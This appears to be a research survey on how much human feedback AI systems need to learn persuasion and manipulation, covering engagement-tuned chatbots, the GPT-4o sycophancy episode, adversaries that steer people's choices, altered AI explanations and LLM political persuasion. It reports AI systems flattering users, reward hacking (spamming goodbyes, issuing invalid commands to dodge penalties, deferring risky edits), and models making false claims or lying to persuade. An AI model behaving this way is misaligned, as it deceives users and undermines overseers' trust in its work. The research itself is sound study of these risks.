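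Han and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3 to score highly on this reward model while staying helpful and safe. They tested two versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each. Users gave 9.7 per cent more hearts when hearts had a small weight in training, and 28 per cent more when the weight was three times as large. The 28 per cent rise is secure, but the 9.7 per cent rise is less so, because reliably detecting a rise from 0.1 to 0.11 per cent takes about 1.7 million prompts per version. But helpfulness scores also fell, by 4 per cent with the smaller weight and 16 per cent with the larger one.

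The stronger version also said goodbye too often. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one. The share of the model's replies containing the word rose from 0.72 per cent to 2.8 per cent. In some conversations the model said goodbye in every reply, even when the user had typed gibberish. This is a mild exploit, because it wins approval through a user habit that has little to do with the quality of the answer.

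If goodbyes double the rate of hearts in ordinary use, confirming the effect would take an estimated 23,500 replies with a goodbye and as many without. The untuned model produces that many goodbyes in about 3.3 million replies. Testing 1,000 equally common phrases, without knowing which mattered, would take about ten million replies, since the same replies can be used to test every phrase. Both totals are well below the 100 million replies that Meta's hearts represent. A search that uses no information about why people react can therefore find a weak exploit at the scale of a popular assistant, provided that a language model supplies the phrases.

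Once trained, the reward model could also replace many live tests. Han and colleagues ran ten versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts, and each version's average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. So they could discard a version that users would like less before any user saw it. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

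### The GPT-4o episode and later disclosures

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

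According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI initially assessed that several changes, including this one, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably amplified the shift. Nobody outside the company can say by how much, because OpenAI did not separate its effect from those of the other changes, such as new ways of using what ChatGPT remembers about a person.

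Users' reactions also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the model. The company had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and relied on the users' reactions. Developers perform *outer-loop selection* when they choose between versions of a system after looking at what each one does. The trial reactions were outcome signals because they helped decide which model everyone would talk to, even though they weren't used for training.

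OpenAI did not disclose how many thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it trained on or how many people were in the trial. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. That user count, the only figure for scale in either of OpenAI's statements, suggests how many ratings the company might have been able to collect but not how many it used. The best-known case of a chatbot that learned to flatter therefore does not show how much feedback such learning takes.

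*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the artificial characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. At each step, engineers at Meta collected users' conversations with the current version, trained reward models to estimate which small changes would make it more engaging, and adjusted it slightly in that direction. Seven of the eight versions they tested on the public beat the baseline in week-long trials. The largest gains were 8.8 per cent in breadth of engagement and 19.4 per cent in depth.

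Nie and colleagues took their main reward from trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies. The product generated millions of real conversations, but the researchers found signals from users' behaviour noisy even after heavy filtering. Of the user signals they tried, they kept only whether a user continued the conversation within ten minutes and whether the user gave a thumbs-up, and they used these to select training examples. They also removed comparisons in which the two replies differed too much in length or number of emojis, because a reward model might have learned to favour these surface features.

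The coding company Cursor retrains its model Composer on users' reactions as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that each cycle draws on billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, but doesn't convert this into a number of reactions. In a live comparison, Composer's edits survived in users' code 2.3 per cent more often, and users sent 3.1 per cent fewer dissatisfied messages.

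Cursor's training also rewarded some tricks. The company had been discarding every example in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model could escape the penalty on a task it was likely to fail by issuing one. A later version put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Both tricks exploited the scoring rules more than any weakness in the users. Jackson and colleagues noticed the tricks and changed the rules. They argue that cheating is harder to sustain when real people need the work done, which is plausible for code, since users can run it, but less so for flattery, since the person giving the feedback may enjoy it.

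### Searches that start almost blind

All the systems described so far began with professional writers or a language model. Interactive evolutionary computation is much closer to blind search. A program makes random changes to a set of melodies, pictures or designs, people score the results, and the program breeds the next generation from the ones they liked.

*From Beethoven to Beyoncé* describes DarwinTunes, an experiment in which a program mutated and recombined short loops of melody, and listeners' preferences determined which survived. The program had no theory of what listeners enjoy, but their choices alone moved the loops towards the harmonies and rhythms of Western pop music. A program could search for ways to manipulate people by the same method, although liking a tune is not the same as being manipulated.

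*A digital DNA system favours the superiority of unidirectional inheritance* describes the same kind of search on a very small scale. Recording a musical score in a noisy room introduced random errors. In each round, 13 volunteers heard five versions, each with more errors than the last, and voted for the one they liked best or disliked least. The winner became the starting point for the next round. Four rounds make about 52 votes. Choosing one of five versions four times supplies at most 9.3 bits of information, slightly less than is needed to pick one transit layout out of 1,000.

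Most searches of this kind run for only a few generations, because a person has to listen to every candidate and gets tired. The program in *Interactive music composition driven by feature evolution* presents four melodies at a time, and the user rates the rhythm and tone of each. By the simple count, finding a strong exploit among 1,000 candidates would take 12,000 trials. At four melodies a round, one listener would need 3,000 rounds, or about 33 hours without a break at ten seconds a melody. The program reduces the work by searching over musical features instead of individual notes, but its designers had to choose those features, which built in some knowledge of what people hear in music.

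### Volumes used and volumes needed

Most of the figures below are the numbers of reactions that organisations happened to have, and could be far above the minimum needed. Fatigue hardly limits a company whose users each react a few times in passing, and such a company has little reason to find out how few reactions would have been enough. Only Chai's experiments show how the gain changed with the amount of feedback.

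Only the program in the last row of the table searched with almost no prior information about people, and even it started from an existing piece of music. The large systems all started with some information about people, so the number of reactions they used cannot show how many a search without such information would need.

| System | Prior | Signal | Volume | Gain | Blind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
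| Campaign ads | Professional ad makers | Stated voting intention | 348 to 717 people per ad, about 500,000 in all | 32 to 61% more votes for the same budget (simulated) | No |
| Chai's chatbot | Language model trained further on novels | Whether the user continues | 62,000 to 24 million replies | Conversations about 4 to 50% longer | No |
| Meta's ad text | Language model trained on good ads | Clicks | At least 11 billion views | Click rate up from 3.1 to 3.3% | No |
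| Meta's assistant | Language model | Love reactions | About 100 million replies | 9.7 to 28% more Love reactions | No |
| GPT-4o update | Language model | Thumbs up and down, among others | Undisclosed | Undisclosed; withdrawn within days | No |
| Meta's characters | Language model | Annotators' comparisons, with some user signals | Millions of conversations | Engagement up by as much as 8.8% (breadth) and 19.4% (depth) | No |
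| Cursor's Composer | Coding model | Edits kept, dissatisfied replies | Billions of tokens per cycle | 2.3% more edits kept, 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies | No |
| Mutated musical score | One existing score | Votes of 13 listeners | About 52 votes | A favourite chosen in each of four rounds | Nearly |

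## How much does a model of human choice save in controlled experiments?

Laboratory experiments on simple choices can show more clearly than companies' records how many interactions a model of human choice saves. Researchers can count every choice people make in these experiments, and some experiments use small neural networks that start with no information about people from human text or earlier users.

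### Training an adversary against a fitted network

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (PNAS, 2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan trained programs, which they call adversaries, to steer people's choices in three simple tasks. An adversary could in principle learn by playing against people directly, but they judged this unfeasible because people take time to respond and training needs many samples. Instead, they had each adversary practise on a model of human choice.

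In the PNAS paper, Dezfouli and colleagues first trained a recurrent neural network on records of people doing a task that no adversary was controlling. This kind of network reads events in order and keeps a running summary of them. After each trial, it received the person's last choice, the reward it brought and whatever was now on the screen, and it gave a probability for each possible next choice. Training raised the probabilities it gave to the choices people had actually made. The networks were tiny, with ten memory cells for one task, eight for another and three for the last. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, had already used this kind of network to imitate the choices of 101 people, two thirds of whom had unipolar or bipolar depression.

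The researchers then froze the network and trained the adversary against it. The adversary controlled what the simulated player saw or earned, and was rewarded whenever that player made the target choice. It learned by trial and error over very many simulated sessions, without any human players.

Finally, the trained adversary faced new people. In two of the tasks, the network ran alongside each session, updating its summary from the real person's choices instead of making its own. The adversary used that summary to decide what to do next.

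In the two-choice task, a person picks the left or right square 100 times and sees either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before each choice, the adversary decides which squares will pay. It tries to make the person prefer one square, the target, but it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each, so it cannot make the target pay more. The network learned from 484 people. Dezfouli and colleagues then tested the adversary on 157 new people, who chose the target 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the rewards had no effect on their preference.

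Simulated sessions show how the adversary did this. It put rewards on the target when the network predicted that the player would choose it, and on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose that one. Some players tended to try the other square, get nothing and go straight back to the target. The adversary then put a reward on the square they had just left. That reward counted towards the required 25, but the player never saw it.

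The go/no-go task is a test of self-control. People press the space bar when they see a common symbol and must hold back when they see a rare one. The common symbol appears on 90 per cent of the 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols. Its network was trained on data from 770 people, and it did not receive the current person's responses. It spread the rare symbols through the session but placed more of them late, when people in the earlier data had made more mistakes. The 139 new people made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. Dezfouli and colleagues left out anyone who made 32 or more errors, so the result applies to fairly attentive players.

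In the trust game, a person receives 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and decides how much to invest. The experimenter triples the investment and passes it to the adversary, which returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of it. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the network on data from 232 people who had received random repayments, then trained one adversary to maximise its own profit and another to equalise the two players' total earnings. The profit-seeking adversary played 209 new people and earned significantly more than one that repaid at random. It repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments, and returned nothing in the last round. The fair adversary played 155 people and left a smaller earnings gap than random repayments had.

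Both of these adversaries were trained against the same network, so changing the goal required no new human data except for the final test. The network learned from only 2,320 investments, which was enough partly because people reacted in every round. A search that received only the final total would have faced the millions of possible sequences that make multi-step exploits take so many trials to find without feedback at each step.

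### The saving in the two-choice task

The 484 people behind the two-choice network supplied 48,400 choices. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the adversary under 18 combinations of settings and checked each one at nine points during training, which gave them 162 versions to choose from. They played each version against the network 2,000 times and kept the one that drew it to the target most often. This comes to

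18 × 9 × 2,000 = 324,000

simulated sessions, or 32.4 million simulated choices, just to choose among adversaries that had already been trained. That is about 670 times as many sessions as people had supplied. Players earned 40 cents for taking part and about 25 cents more if they chose at random, so running the same sessions with people would have cost about $210,000. At those rates, the 484 sessions behind the network cost about $315.

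The ratio of 670 exaggerates the saving, however, because simulated sessions cost almost nothing and researchers have no reason to limit them. For the go/no-go task, the researchers compared just two versions of the adversary over 1,500 simulated sessions each, a total of 3,000, which is only about four times the number of people whose data they had used. Both totals reflect how thoroughly the researchers chose to check their work, and a researcher who had to pay for every session would have checked less.

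It is harder to estimate how many people the training itself would have required. The two-choice adversary trained for up to 900,000 iterations under each combination of settings, but an iteration is an adjustment to the program's internal weights, not an interaction. The algorithm stores up to 400,000 past steps, equivalent to 4,000 sessions, and learns from the same steps repeatedly, so it could have needed far fewer new choices than iterations. A different algorithm might have needed far fewer choices and iterations, especially if it searched over a few features of a reward schedule, such as how early the target's rewards come, instead of deciding every reward separately.

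Counting the human interactions needed to compare finished designs on real people would give a better estimate of the saving. A public competition made such a comparison with the same two-choice task.

### The Choice Engineering Competition

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) invited researchers to compete at biasing people's choices. Entrants had to place 25 rewards on each side over 100 trials, and whoever drew players to the target side most often would win. The aim was to find out whether quantitative models of choice would do better than qualitative psychological principles. With a quantitative model, a designer can calculate how strongly any reward schedule should bias a player, while a designer using a principle such as "first impressions last" has to judge which schedule applies it best. The organisers published data from earlier players to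 help entrants tune their models, and Dezfouli and colleagues used data from the same source to fit their network.

The competition had two tracks. In the static track, an entrant submitted a complete schedule in advance, and every player got the same one. About 6 × 10⁴⁶ schedules obey the rules, so specifying one takes about 155 bits of information. Nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of them on people, although many similar schedules must work about equally well. In the dynamic track, an entrant submitted a program that placed the next rewards based on the player's choices so far. Such a program can adapt to players who alternate, persist or wander.

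The organisers recruited 3,521 people, each of whom played one session against one entry. They used a method called successive rejects, which sends more players to the entries that have done best so far.

The winning entry did not use a fitted model. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes it as a dynamic program named RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick"), based on the idea that people enjoy finding a pattern and dislike losing it. The program first rewards every second choice of the target side, then every third, fourth and fifth, so a player who stays on that side keeps discovering how the pattern has changed. If the player tries the other side, the pattern stops and returns only when the player commits to the target again. The program assigns the other side's rewards to moments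 when the player is likely to be checking the pattern on the target side, and leaves any remaining ones until the end.

Two nearly identical versions of RaCaS got 262 players to choose the target 69.8 per cent of the time. The players won about 25 rewards each, no more than they would have won by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices most evenly won an average of 28, and the others won 24.6. The players were trying to earn money, but those who followed the pattern most closely tended to earn less than they could have.

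*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), the organisers' paper, concludes instead that quantitative models were the most successful way to shape behaviour in the competition. But RaCaS beat every other entry in both tracks, so this can be true only among the static schedules, and even there the advantage was small. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the program's designers, reports that their best static schedule, also designed by hand, drew players to the target about 64 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from the static winner. Their schedule placed most of the target's rewards early and hid the other side's rewards just after a target reward, when people seldom switch.

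Whether a program reacted to each player mattered more than whether it used a model or a principle. Both versions of RaCaS beat the best static schedule by about five percentage points. An adaptive program collects up to 100 outcome signals from each person in a single session, so counting people understates how much feedback it gets.

The competition also allows a more careful estimate of the saving from Dezfouli and colleagues' network. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' results imply that players facing the same program differed with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. With that much variation, telling apart two adversaries whose averages differ by five points takes about 180 people for each. Comparing all 162 versions of the two-choice adversary on people would take about 29,000 sessions, and comparing one version from each of the 18 combinations would take about 3,200. The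 network therefore reduced the number of people needed for this selection by a factor of roughly 7 to 60. Dropping poor versions early would reduce both session counts, but training the adversaries on people would add an unknown and probably much larger number.

### An idea in place of a dataset

RaCaS, an idea that fits into one sentence, scored 69.8 per cent, about the same as the 70 per cent scored by the PNAS adversary, which used a network fitted to 484 people. The two faced different groups of players, and people varied so much that the true averages could differ by about three points in either direction.

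The idea is a model of human choice, held in the designers' heads instead of in a network's weights, and it was a good enough prior that very little testing was necessary. An average shift of 20 points is so large compared with the differences between players that about eight people, each making 100 choices, would usually be enough to show that RaCaS works. The competition needed thousands because it had to rank the entries, some of which were close together.

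The designers had some human feedback when they came up with the idea. According to *Behind RaCaS*, they tested their static schedules on themselves and on colleagues, who clicked through hundreds of trials. The colleagues kept saying that they had worked out the logic or knew how to get the rewards, which suggested that people were drawn to the feeling of understanding the pattern as well as to the money. One designer, who had studied psychology, connected this to research on people's need for control. The designers then adjusted the program in further tests within their group. With the colleagues' comments, they learned from a few hundred trials roughly what the network learned from 48,400 choices without comments.

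RaCaS was the best entry in a competition. Other designers also had ideas about human psychology, but their programs drew players less strongly. Nobody could have known beforehand that attraction to patterns would work best. The designers' knowledge of psychology produced a short list of promising designs, but the organisers still had to test them on people to find the strongest. Dezfouli and colleagues, by contrast, selected a single adversary in simulation, and it worked on the people they tested it on.

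The designers also did not need to know exactly why their idea worked, because a rough principle was accurate enough to influence behaviour. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues could not tell whether players valued predictability, a sense of control or correct guesses for their own sake, and reduced fear of uncertainty might also explain the result.

The comparison shows that restricting behavioural data would not always protect people from manipulation. Dezfouli and colleagues' method had no source of knowledge about people other than the 48,400 choices, so it would have failed without them. But withholding the data would not have stopped a designer who already suspected that people like patterns, or a system that had learned the same hypothesis from psychology texts.

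### Learning from smaller and older records

A useful model of choice does not always require hundreds of people. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin studied people making decisions with help from an AI system. For each case, participants saw the system's recommendation and a chart of how much each fact had supposedly contributed to it. The four tasks were to predict a person's income, predict whether a defendant would reoffend, detect bias in a text and detect toxic language. Between 42 and 80 people did each task, and each made 15 decisions with the system's help.

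Li and Yin trained a small network on these decisions, and it predicted people's answers with 65 to 79 per cent accuracy. They then used it to alter the charts. A program started from random values and repeatedly adjusted the contribution shown for each fact, so that the network became more likely to give the answer Li and Yin wanted while the chart still appeared to support the recommendation. For example, they tried to make participants judge that men earned more than $50,000 and women did not. The program did not need access to the AI system whose reasoning the charts were supposed to explain. The network learned how people respond to recommendations and charts only from the recorded decisions, although it used a pre-trained language model to represent the wording in the two tasks that involved text.

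New participants who saw the altered charts made significantly less fair decisions in three of the four tasks than people who saw standard ones, though in each of those tasks the effect was clear on only one of the two measures of fairness. Participants still rated the altered charts about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the standard ones. The altered charts fully qualify as exploits because people relied on an account of the system's reasoning that they had no way to check. When Li and Yin instead used the same method to encourage people to accept good recommendations and reject bad ones, accuracy improved in three of the four tasks.

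A program can also learn to influence people without practising on a simulated player. Dezfouli and colleagues mention this as an alternative to their own method. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) tested it in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, using a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, in which two players share a kitchen and earn points by delivering soups. The program learned entirely from recordings of people playing with one another. From these it estimated how many points each action would eventually lead to, which depends partly on what the other player does next. Its estimates therefore partly reflected how people respond, even though in the first experiment no separate part of the program predicted their moves. The researchers also gave it some knowledge of the game by describing the kitchen through 64 hand-picked features,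 such as the distance to the nearest plate.

The recordings in that experiment consisted of 25 games. Hong and colleagues then changed the scoring in one kitchen so that a soup was worth double if the human partner delivered it. The program learned to leave a plate on the counter beside its partner. In one session the partner dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. Nobody in the recordings had used this strategy, but some players had put plates down on counters, and others had picked up plates that happened to be nearby. The program combined these two behaviours. It scored higher with human partners than programs that imitated the recorded players, and higher than one that had trained against copies of itself.

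In a second experiment, Hong and colleagues added a component that inferred the partner's strategy from recent moves. The program learned from 20 recorded games for each kitchen to block its partner's path to the onions when tomato soup was worth more, and to step aside once the partner went for tomatoes. These recordings probably contained attempts at influence, because one player in each pair knew about the tomato bonus and the other did not. To check that the extra points came from changing people's behaviour, the researchers paired each program with a scripted partner that always fetched onions. All the programs then scored about the same.

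Only ten people took part in the tests, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The influence helped both players, but Hong and colleagues warn that the same method would work against people if it were given the wrong objective.

| Task | Human record used | New people tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-choice task (Dezfouli and colleagues) | 484 people, 48,400 choices | 157 | Target chosen 70% of the time, against 50% |
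| Go/no-go task (Dezfouli and colleagues) | 770 people, 269,500 trials | 139 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 |
| Trust game (Dezfouli and colleagues) | 232 people, 2,320 investments | 209 for profit, 155 for fairness | Higher profit; smaller earnings gap |
| Altered AI explanations (Li and Yin) | 42 to 80 people per task, 630 to 1,200 decisions | 65 to 92 per task | Less fair decisions in three of four tasks |
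| Cooking game, first experiment (Hong and colleagues) | 25 games, about 60,000 moves | 10 | Higher scores than programs that imitated people |

The number of recorded decisions varies more than 400-fold across these experiments, and the experiment with the most decisions did not produce the most striking effect. How much data a model needs depends on how predictable people are in the task and how many different situations the model has to cover. All five tasks are narrow, with only a handful of possible responses at each step. An open conversation allows far more responses, and a network that started with no knowledge of language would need much more data to predict them.

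### When the fitted model is wrong

A model fitted to ordinary behaviour may fail when an adversary produces situations that ordinary behaviour never included, a problem called extrapolation error. The network was trained on how people respond to common patterns of reward, so its predictions for very strange patterns are guesses. An adversary searching for the highest score will tend to find patterns where those guesses overestimate its score, and will then perform worse on real people than it did in simulation.

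The PNAS paper's results are consistent with a modest loss of this kind. The two-choice adversary led the network to choose the target 76.4 per cent of the time but people only 70 per cent, so it lost about a quarter of its advantage over chance. The trust-game adversaries also did slightly worse with people than in simulation. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people who supplied the data may have differed from those in the test, which could explain part of the gap. The researchers had kept their networks small to limit extrapolation error.

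An adversary loses much more of its effectiveness when it is trained on a model of the wrong kind of learner. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each option and favours the option with the higher estimate. This adversary drew Q-learners to the target 73.4 per cent of the time, but drew the network fitted to people there only 58.1 per cent of the time. The adversary trained on that network did even worse against Q-learners, at 55.2 per cent. Both transfer tests took place entirely in simulation.

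Dan and Loewenstein found the same weakness in simulations they ran before the competition. A static schedule designed for a Q-learner led it to choose the target 64 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for a schedule designed for a different model of choice. A simple schedule that put all the target's rewards first and all the other side's last did slightly better than the mismatched one, at 55 per cent. For dynamic schedules, using the wrong model cut the figure from 70 to 52 per cent.

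If people responded as the fitted network did, the Q-learning adversary would move them eight points above chance, even though it knew only the textbook theory of learning and had never learned from their play. Fewer than 40 people would usually be enough to confirm an effect of that size.

A model that predicts people's choices well can also be a poor practice partner. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained to imitate participants in psychology experiments, on a two-choice task in which the better option changes. The paper compared Centaur with a very simple model that repeats its previous choice with a fixed probability. The simple model predicted people's next choices reasonably well, because people often repeat their choices. But it ignores rewards, so it cannot learn which option is better when it plays on its own. Centaur had similar trouble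 when it played on its own. In some runs it chose the same option every time, and in others it seemed to switch at random. An adversary that practised against such a player could learn tactics that would be useless against people.

Individuals also differ widely, which average results don't show. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues used networks of only four units to analyse adversarial versions of the two-choice and go/no-go tasks. They found that 36 per cent of people resisted the manipulation, and that a baseline measure of a person's behaviour predicted their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60. An adversary with that information could target the people most likely to give way. George and colleagues propose using the same networks defensively, by fitting one to each user's records and looking for changes outside the normal range.

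The usual remedy for extrapolation error is to test the adversary on people, add their responses to the data and refit the model. Dezfouli and colleagues describe this loop and expect it to work in many cases. Researchers with benign aims have already built it into their methods. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* describes a system that learned to share out money in an investment game in ways that players would vote for. The researchers trained virtual players to imitate people, used these virtual players to train the system, and then tested it on new participants, whose play they could use to improve both the virtual players and the system.

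*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (2025) started from a broader dataset of more than 500 four-player games in which people shared a common resource. The researchers deliberately varied the rules for distributing the resource, and more than 200 of the games used an early version of the system they were developing. Their virtual players therefore learned from people's reactions to unusual rules as well as familiar ones. Each further round of data collection like this takes hundreds more games with people, but the search itself still runs on the virtual players.

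## How persuasive are language models before they receive any feedback?

Unlike the small networks in the choice experiments, a language model has learned from trillions of words of human writing before anyone asks it to persuade. Researchers can therefore measure how persuasive it is before it receives any feedback on which arguments work, and then how much it improves after training on people's reactions.

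*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a UK AI Security Institute study, reports the largest comparison of this kind, covering 19 models and 707 political issues. Adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked for two to ten turns with a model that was trying to persuade them of it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference, in points, between the two groups' average final ratings.

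An effect of ten points could mean that everyone moved ten points, or that one person in five moved 50. It doesn't mean that 10 per cent of people changed sides. The study's three experiments included 42,357 different people, but had 76,977 participants in total because many people took part more than once.

### What "no feedback" means here

In this section, "no feedback" means no feedback about persuasion. At the start of the study, the models had received no training aimed at persuasion, but they had already learned a lot about people. Meta trained the Llama 3.1 models on 15.6 trillion tokens of text. OpenAI and xAI had also put their models through further training that they don't disclose, and companies commonly use human ratings at that stage.

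Some of the open models come closer to having had no feedback, because Hackenburg and colleagues trained them only to imitate 100,000 ordinary conversations, without using ratings. But each model still received the participant's messages during a conversation and could adjust its next reply.

To see how much conversation mattered, the researchers also showed some people a fixed 200-word message. GPT-4o's message moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 2.9 points more than the message did. For GPT-4.5, the message moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation moved people 3.6 points more. So text that the model wrote before the reader had reacted to anything produced about two thirds of the effect of a conversation. The remaining third isn't all due to the reader's replies, since a conversation also gives the model room for more arguments.

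### Results without persuasion training

In conversation, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o shifted people's views by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8. GPT-4.5 shifted them by 10.5 points and Grok-3 by about 9. The two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, averaged 7.3 points. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

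Few people would be needed to confirm effects this large. For ratings, the sample-size formula becomes

*n* = 7.85 × 2σ² / Δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of people's final ratings after allowing for their initial opinions, and Δ is the effect in points. The margins of error in the study imply that σ is roughly 16, which makes *n* about 4,000/Δ². About 55 people in each group would usually be enough to show that the older GPT-4o persuades, and about 110 would be enough for a model that moves people by six points. No search comes before this test, because the model's first attempt already works.

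When a language model is asked to argue a political case, nearly all of its outputs persuade. A smaller share are exploits, since many of the arguments are sound, but the study doesn't measure that share.

### What tens of thousands of human outcomes added

To make the models more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues first trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful earlier conversations. This increased persuasion by 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. A conversation can succeed because the participant was easy to persuade, so the models probably learned less about good arguments than the conversations' success would suggest.

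The researchers got better results with a reward model, which they trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the Llama models' persuasive effect. In an earlier version of the paper, Hackenburg and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter model's effect rose from about six points to nine, matching the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024.

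But the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, so its choices of replies for the small Llama drew on GPT-4o's existing knowledge of people as well as what it had learned from the 56,283 conversations. The three-point rise may therefore overstate how much the human outcomes helped.

For the models from OpenAI and xAI, the same method added 0.6 points on average to a baseline of 9.8. One experiment found no gain and another found a gain of 0.8 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies vary less, so the reward model has less to choose from. Their reward model compared only replies written under the same instructions, and they think one that chose between whole strategies could achieve more.

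In relative terms, the reward model made the Llama models about 32 per cent more persuasive and the other models about 6 per cent. Chai's smallest reward model, trained on 62,000 chatbot replies, lengthened conversations by about 4 per cent. The signals differ too much to compare exactly, but in both cases tens of thousands of outcomes made a modest difference to an already fluent system.

Changing a model's instructions produced a similar gain without any new training on persuasion. The researchers gave each model one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral values or simply to be as persuasive as possible. An instruction to supply facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Telling the model to appeal to moral values worked less well than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Personalization, which gave the model or the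 reward model information such as the participant's age, party and reasons for their opinion, added 0.4 points.

| Change | Persuasion outcomes used in training | Gain in points | People per group to confirm the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating successful conversations (Llama) | About 9,000 | 0.3, not reliable | 60,000, if real |
| Reward model (Llama) | 56,283 | 2.3 | 750 |
| Reward model (OpenAI and xAI models) | 56,283 | 0.6 | 10,000 |
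| Instruction to use facts | None | 2.3 | 750 |
| Personalization | None to 56,283, depending on the method | 0.4 | 22,000 |
| OpenAI's retraining of GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 3.5 | 330 |
| Ten times more computing in pre-training (open models) | None | 1.8 | 1,200 |

The last column uses the same rough value of σ and counts only the people needed to confirm a gain, not those whose reactions were used in training.

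Developers can get the 2.3 points from the instruction without human feedback only if they already know which instruction to give. The researchers took their eight candidates from published work on persuasion, and the best beat the second best by 0.9 points. Detecting a gap of that size takes about 4,700 conversations for each instruction, or roughly 38,000 for all eight. Developers can therefore use human outcomes to choose a model's instructions, which can make it more persuasive without changing its weights.

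The largest gain in the table is between OpenAI's two versions of GPT-4o, which were probably the same size. The newer one did 3.5 points better in a direct comparison. This gain is the hardest to interpret because OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it changed. If the retraining used ratings from ordinary users, then feedback unrelated to politics made the model better at political persuasion.

The gain from pre-training is the study's closest measure of how much a richer prior helps. Among open models with identical later training, each tenfold increase in pre-training computing added 1.8 points, nearly as much as the reward model did. But larger models contain more knowledge about everything, so knowledge about people accounts for only part of the gain.

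### The loss of accuracy

More persuasive models also made more false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The checking model rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 62 per cent of claims as accurate when GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. With the same instruction to use facts, GPT-4.5's accuracy rating fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another.

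OpenAI's retraining of GPT-4o lowered accuracy by about 12.5 percentage points, and the reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 points. But imitating successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points and left persuasion almost unchanged.

The number of claims seems to matter more than whether they are false. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. The false claims may therefore be a by-product of making many claims quickly. The study's most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training moved people by 15.9 points and made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate.

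### Persuasion by information and manipulation

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. By this definition, giving someone a true and relevant fact about housing policy is persuasion, even if it moves them by 20 points. Much of what Hackenburg and colleagues measured was probably persuasion in this sense.

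The boundary is hard to apply to a nine-minute conversation with more than 20 claims. Participants could have checked any one claim, but they had no time to check them all. A false claim that persuades someone under these conditions is an exploit, and a one-sided selection of true claims can be one too.

Whether a model needs falsehoods to persuade people also depends on what it is arguing for. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk to a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. Several leading models substantially raised belief in the theory when arguing for it and substantially lowered belief when arguing against it. Arguing for the truth was not consistently more effective. Participants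 found the model more informative and collaborative when it argued for the theory.

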